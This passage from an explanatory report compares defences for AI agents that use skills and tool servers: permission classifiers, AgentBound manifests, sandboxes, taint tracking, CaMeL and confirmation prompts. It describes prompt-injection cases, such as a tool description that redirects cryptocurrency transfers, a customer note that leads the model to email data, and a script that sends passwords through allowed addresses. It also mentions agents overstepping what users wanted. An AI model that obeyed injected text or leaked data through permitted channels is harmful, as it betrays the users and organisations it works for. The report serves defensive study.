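The classifier did worse on real mistakes. In Anthropic's test of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, an earlier version missed 17%. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier also blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

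Auto mode probably did little to stop the 720 failed attacks described earlier. In the same evaluation, Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% without auto mode or any other additional safeguard.

### Permission manifests and AgentBound

A permission manifest is a file that lists what a program needs, much like the permissions of a phone app. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, combined manifests for MCP servers with a sandbox that enforces them. It works in four steps:

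1. The developer lists the general capabilities that the server needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. A language model can draft this list from the server's code.
2. When the agent starts the server, the user approves specific permissions, such as access to one folder and one web address.
3. AgentBound runs the server in a container that has only those permissions.
4. If the agent requests a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound stops the server.

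Most of the protection comes from the specific permissions in step 2. Among the 296 popular servers that Bühler and colleagues examined, the generated manifests listed outgoing connections for 83%, environment variables for 80% and reading files for 74%. If a manifest allowed all three without further limits, a malicious server could still steal an access key.

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It blocked the attacks in eight cases, failed in five, and could stop only some of the attacks in the last, which combined several. In one of the eight, a maps server secretly switched from Google's address to an attacker's, and AgentBound blocked the connection because the new address was not on the server's list of allowed addresses.

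AgentBound failed to stop an attack in which the description of a server that tells the time contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another server's tool. The model used a permitted tool at a permitted address and changed only the recipient, so no limit applied. AgentBound also let through a database attack, because the vulnerable server needed the database for its normal work.

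The sandbox added less than a millisecond to each operation and about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's startup. Bühler and colleagues did not measure how often it blocked legitimate work, but their tests of the generated manifests give some idea. They sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% of the developers did not reply. The 80.9% accuracy in the paper's abstract corresponds to 17 correct manifests out of the 21 that developers judged.

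The researchers also wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand. The generated manifest matched the handwritten one for 28 of them. Of the 29 differences in the rest, 23 were capabilities the generator had left out, which could stop part of the server from working. The other six would have given a server access it did not need. A developer should review a generated manifest before using it.

### Sandboxes and allowed addresses

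A client can also sandbox the commands and scripts that a skill uses. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox in which the operating system enforces file and network limits on every shell command and any program it starts. The limits therefore apply to `totals.py` even if the model never reads its code.

By default, this sandbox blocks changes to files outside the working folder and sends network traffic through a proxy, which Anthropic uses to restrict the domains a program can reach. This block does not stop a program from reading those files, so passwords stored in them need a separate rule that prevents reading.

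The proxy checks where traffic is going but not what it contains. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com may let data out, since an attacker can have an account there too. If the agent posted the company's passwords to the attacker's project, the proxy would allow it because the domain is approved.

Checking each tool call has the same weakness. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested per-call permissions and found that they could not detect sensitive content in an ordinary argument to an approved destination. Very strict permissions also interfered with legitimate calls whose arguments differed from the expected ones.

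### Taint tracking

Taint tracking follows labelled data through later steps, much as SkillDetonate follows its markers, but during the agent's real work. Before each tool call, the system checks the labels against its rules. If confidential sales figures may go only to staff, the system can block an email that would send them to an outsider, even though the mail server is on the list of allowed addresses.

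Badhe and Tiwari also tested this approach in SkillSec-Eval. The attacks used tools without authorisation, passed private data to untrusted places, or combined harmless skills in a harmful way. All of them succeeded without a defence, and 23% succeeded with taint tracking and permission checks before every call.

The system blocked 87% of unauthorised operations but tracked sensitive data with only 67% accuracy. Badhe and Tiwari attribute the remaining attacks to its use of text matching to follow labels. For example, the private data might be "Northern sales fell from £420,000 to £310,000", and the model might write that the north had a bad week and was down about a quarter. The new sentence reveals the main fact but shares no figures with the original, so it loses the label.

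Another option is to label everything the model writes after reading private data. This keeps the label through any rewording, but it also labels harmless text. The sales records contain customers' notes, so the weekly report always involves both private data and untrusted content. Blocking every outgoing email in these sessions would break the lethal trifecta, but it would also stop the report from being sent.

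Badhe and Tiwari do not report how many attacks they ran or how many legitimate tasks the defence blocked. The drop from 100% to 23% shows that runtime checks can stop many attacks that nothing else would, but it doesn't show how much usefulness a company would lose by using these checks.

### The weekly report under three configurations

Suppose the sales team runs `weekly-sales-report` in one of three configurations, without asking anyone to confirm individual actions:

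- **Full user rights:** the agent, its tools and its scripts can do anything that the person running them can do.
- **Sandbox with an address allowlist:** they can read the sales data and the skill's folder, write to one output folder, and connect only to the company's database, document service and mail server.
- **Taint tracking:** the sandbox stays in place, and the client also labels the sales figures as confidential and blocks labelled data from going to anyone outside the staff directory. It follows labels by matching text.

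The table assumes that the model follows any hostile instructions it reads.

| Attack | Full user rights | Sandbox with an address allowlist | Taint tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `totals.py` sends saved passwords to the attacker's server | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| `totals.py` deletes the user's other documents | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| Someone adds an outsider to `recipients.md` | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
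| `totals.py` uploads the figures to the attacker's account on the document service | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked only if the client tracks data inside scripts and the rules distinguish between accounts |
| A customer's note gets the model to email them the results in its own words | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| SKILL.md leaves returned goods out of the totals | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

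The upload to the document service steals data through an allowed address. The team needs that service for the report, so it can't remove the address from the list. But `totals.py` only adds up figures and needs no network access. If the team gives each program its own limits, it can block the script from uploading anything, which stops this attack without taint tracking.

The team could similarly replace `send_email` with a tool that sends only to the separately approved recipient list suggested earlier. An attacker who edited `recipients.md` would then achieve nothing, and the model could not email a customer.

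Neither change would catch the missing returns, because a wrong total breaks no limit on files, addresses or recipients.

### Keeping untrusted text away from planning

A client can also separate the model that chooses actions from the text that an attacker might control. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes one such design, CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. For the weekly report, it could work like this:

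1. A privileged model reads the manager's request and writes a short program that queries the sales, adds them up, fills in the template and emails five people.
2. If the report needs a summary of customers' notes, the program sends the notes to a quarantined model, which cannot call tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks that record against the security rules. If a recipient's address came from a customer's note, it can block the email.

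A hostile note could still make the summary false, but it could not add another email to the program, because the privileged model never read the note.

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's, while *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports a modest loss of usefulness. The loss probably depends heavily on the task. The privileged model can plan a weekly report because the steps are predictable, but if a manager asks the agent to do whatever a client's email requests, the model can't plan the work without knowing what the email says.

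The separation can also fail when several agents work together. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, one agent queries a database, another coordinates the work and a third handles email. Hostile text reaches the first two as tool results, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted. But the email agent receives the text as part of the task, so its privileged model treats it as a trusted instruction and sends private information to the attacker. To prevent this, messages between agents would have to record where their contents came from.

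Skills pose a more basic problem for this design. If the privileged model reads SKILL.md, a hostile author can influence the plan. If only the quarantined model reads it, the agent can't use the skill's instructions to plan its steps. Tool definitions raise a similar problem, because the privileged model needs them to write a program that uses the tools.

An organisation could let the privileged model read only skills and definitions that the organisation has reviewed and pinned. The design would then protect the agent against hostile emails, web pages and order notes, but not against a malicious skill that passed the review.

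### Prompts or a sandbox?

The best argument for confirmation prompts is that a person may know things that no rule covers. A manager who sees an unfamiliar name among the recipients can stop the email, even though the tool and the mail server are both permitted. Prompts also need almost no configuration and can be used for tasks that nobody planned for.

A sandbox applies the same limits to the hundredth command as to the first. It also restricts what happens inside a script, which an approval prompt to run `totals.py` would not show. The main drawback is maintenance. Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer weakens the isolation. According to Model Context Protocol, developers of autonomous agents tend to see approval prompts as friction and rely on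 sandboxing instead.

The evidence favours a sandbox for routine actions, because people who approve dozens of similar commands stop noticing the dangerous ones. Permission prompts make more sense for the few actions where the right choice depends on what the user wants. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of Claude's plans. Many of those plan rejections are probably about the plan's quality, not its safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention when they have a real decision to make.

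For the weekly report, the client could run the queries and the script in a sandbox without asking, then show the manager one prompt before sending the email. That prompt should list the recipients by name and highlight anyone who did not receive last week's report.
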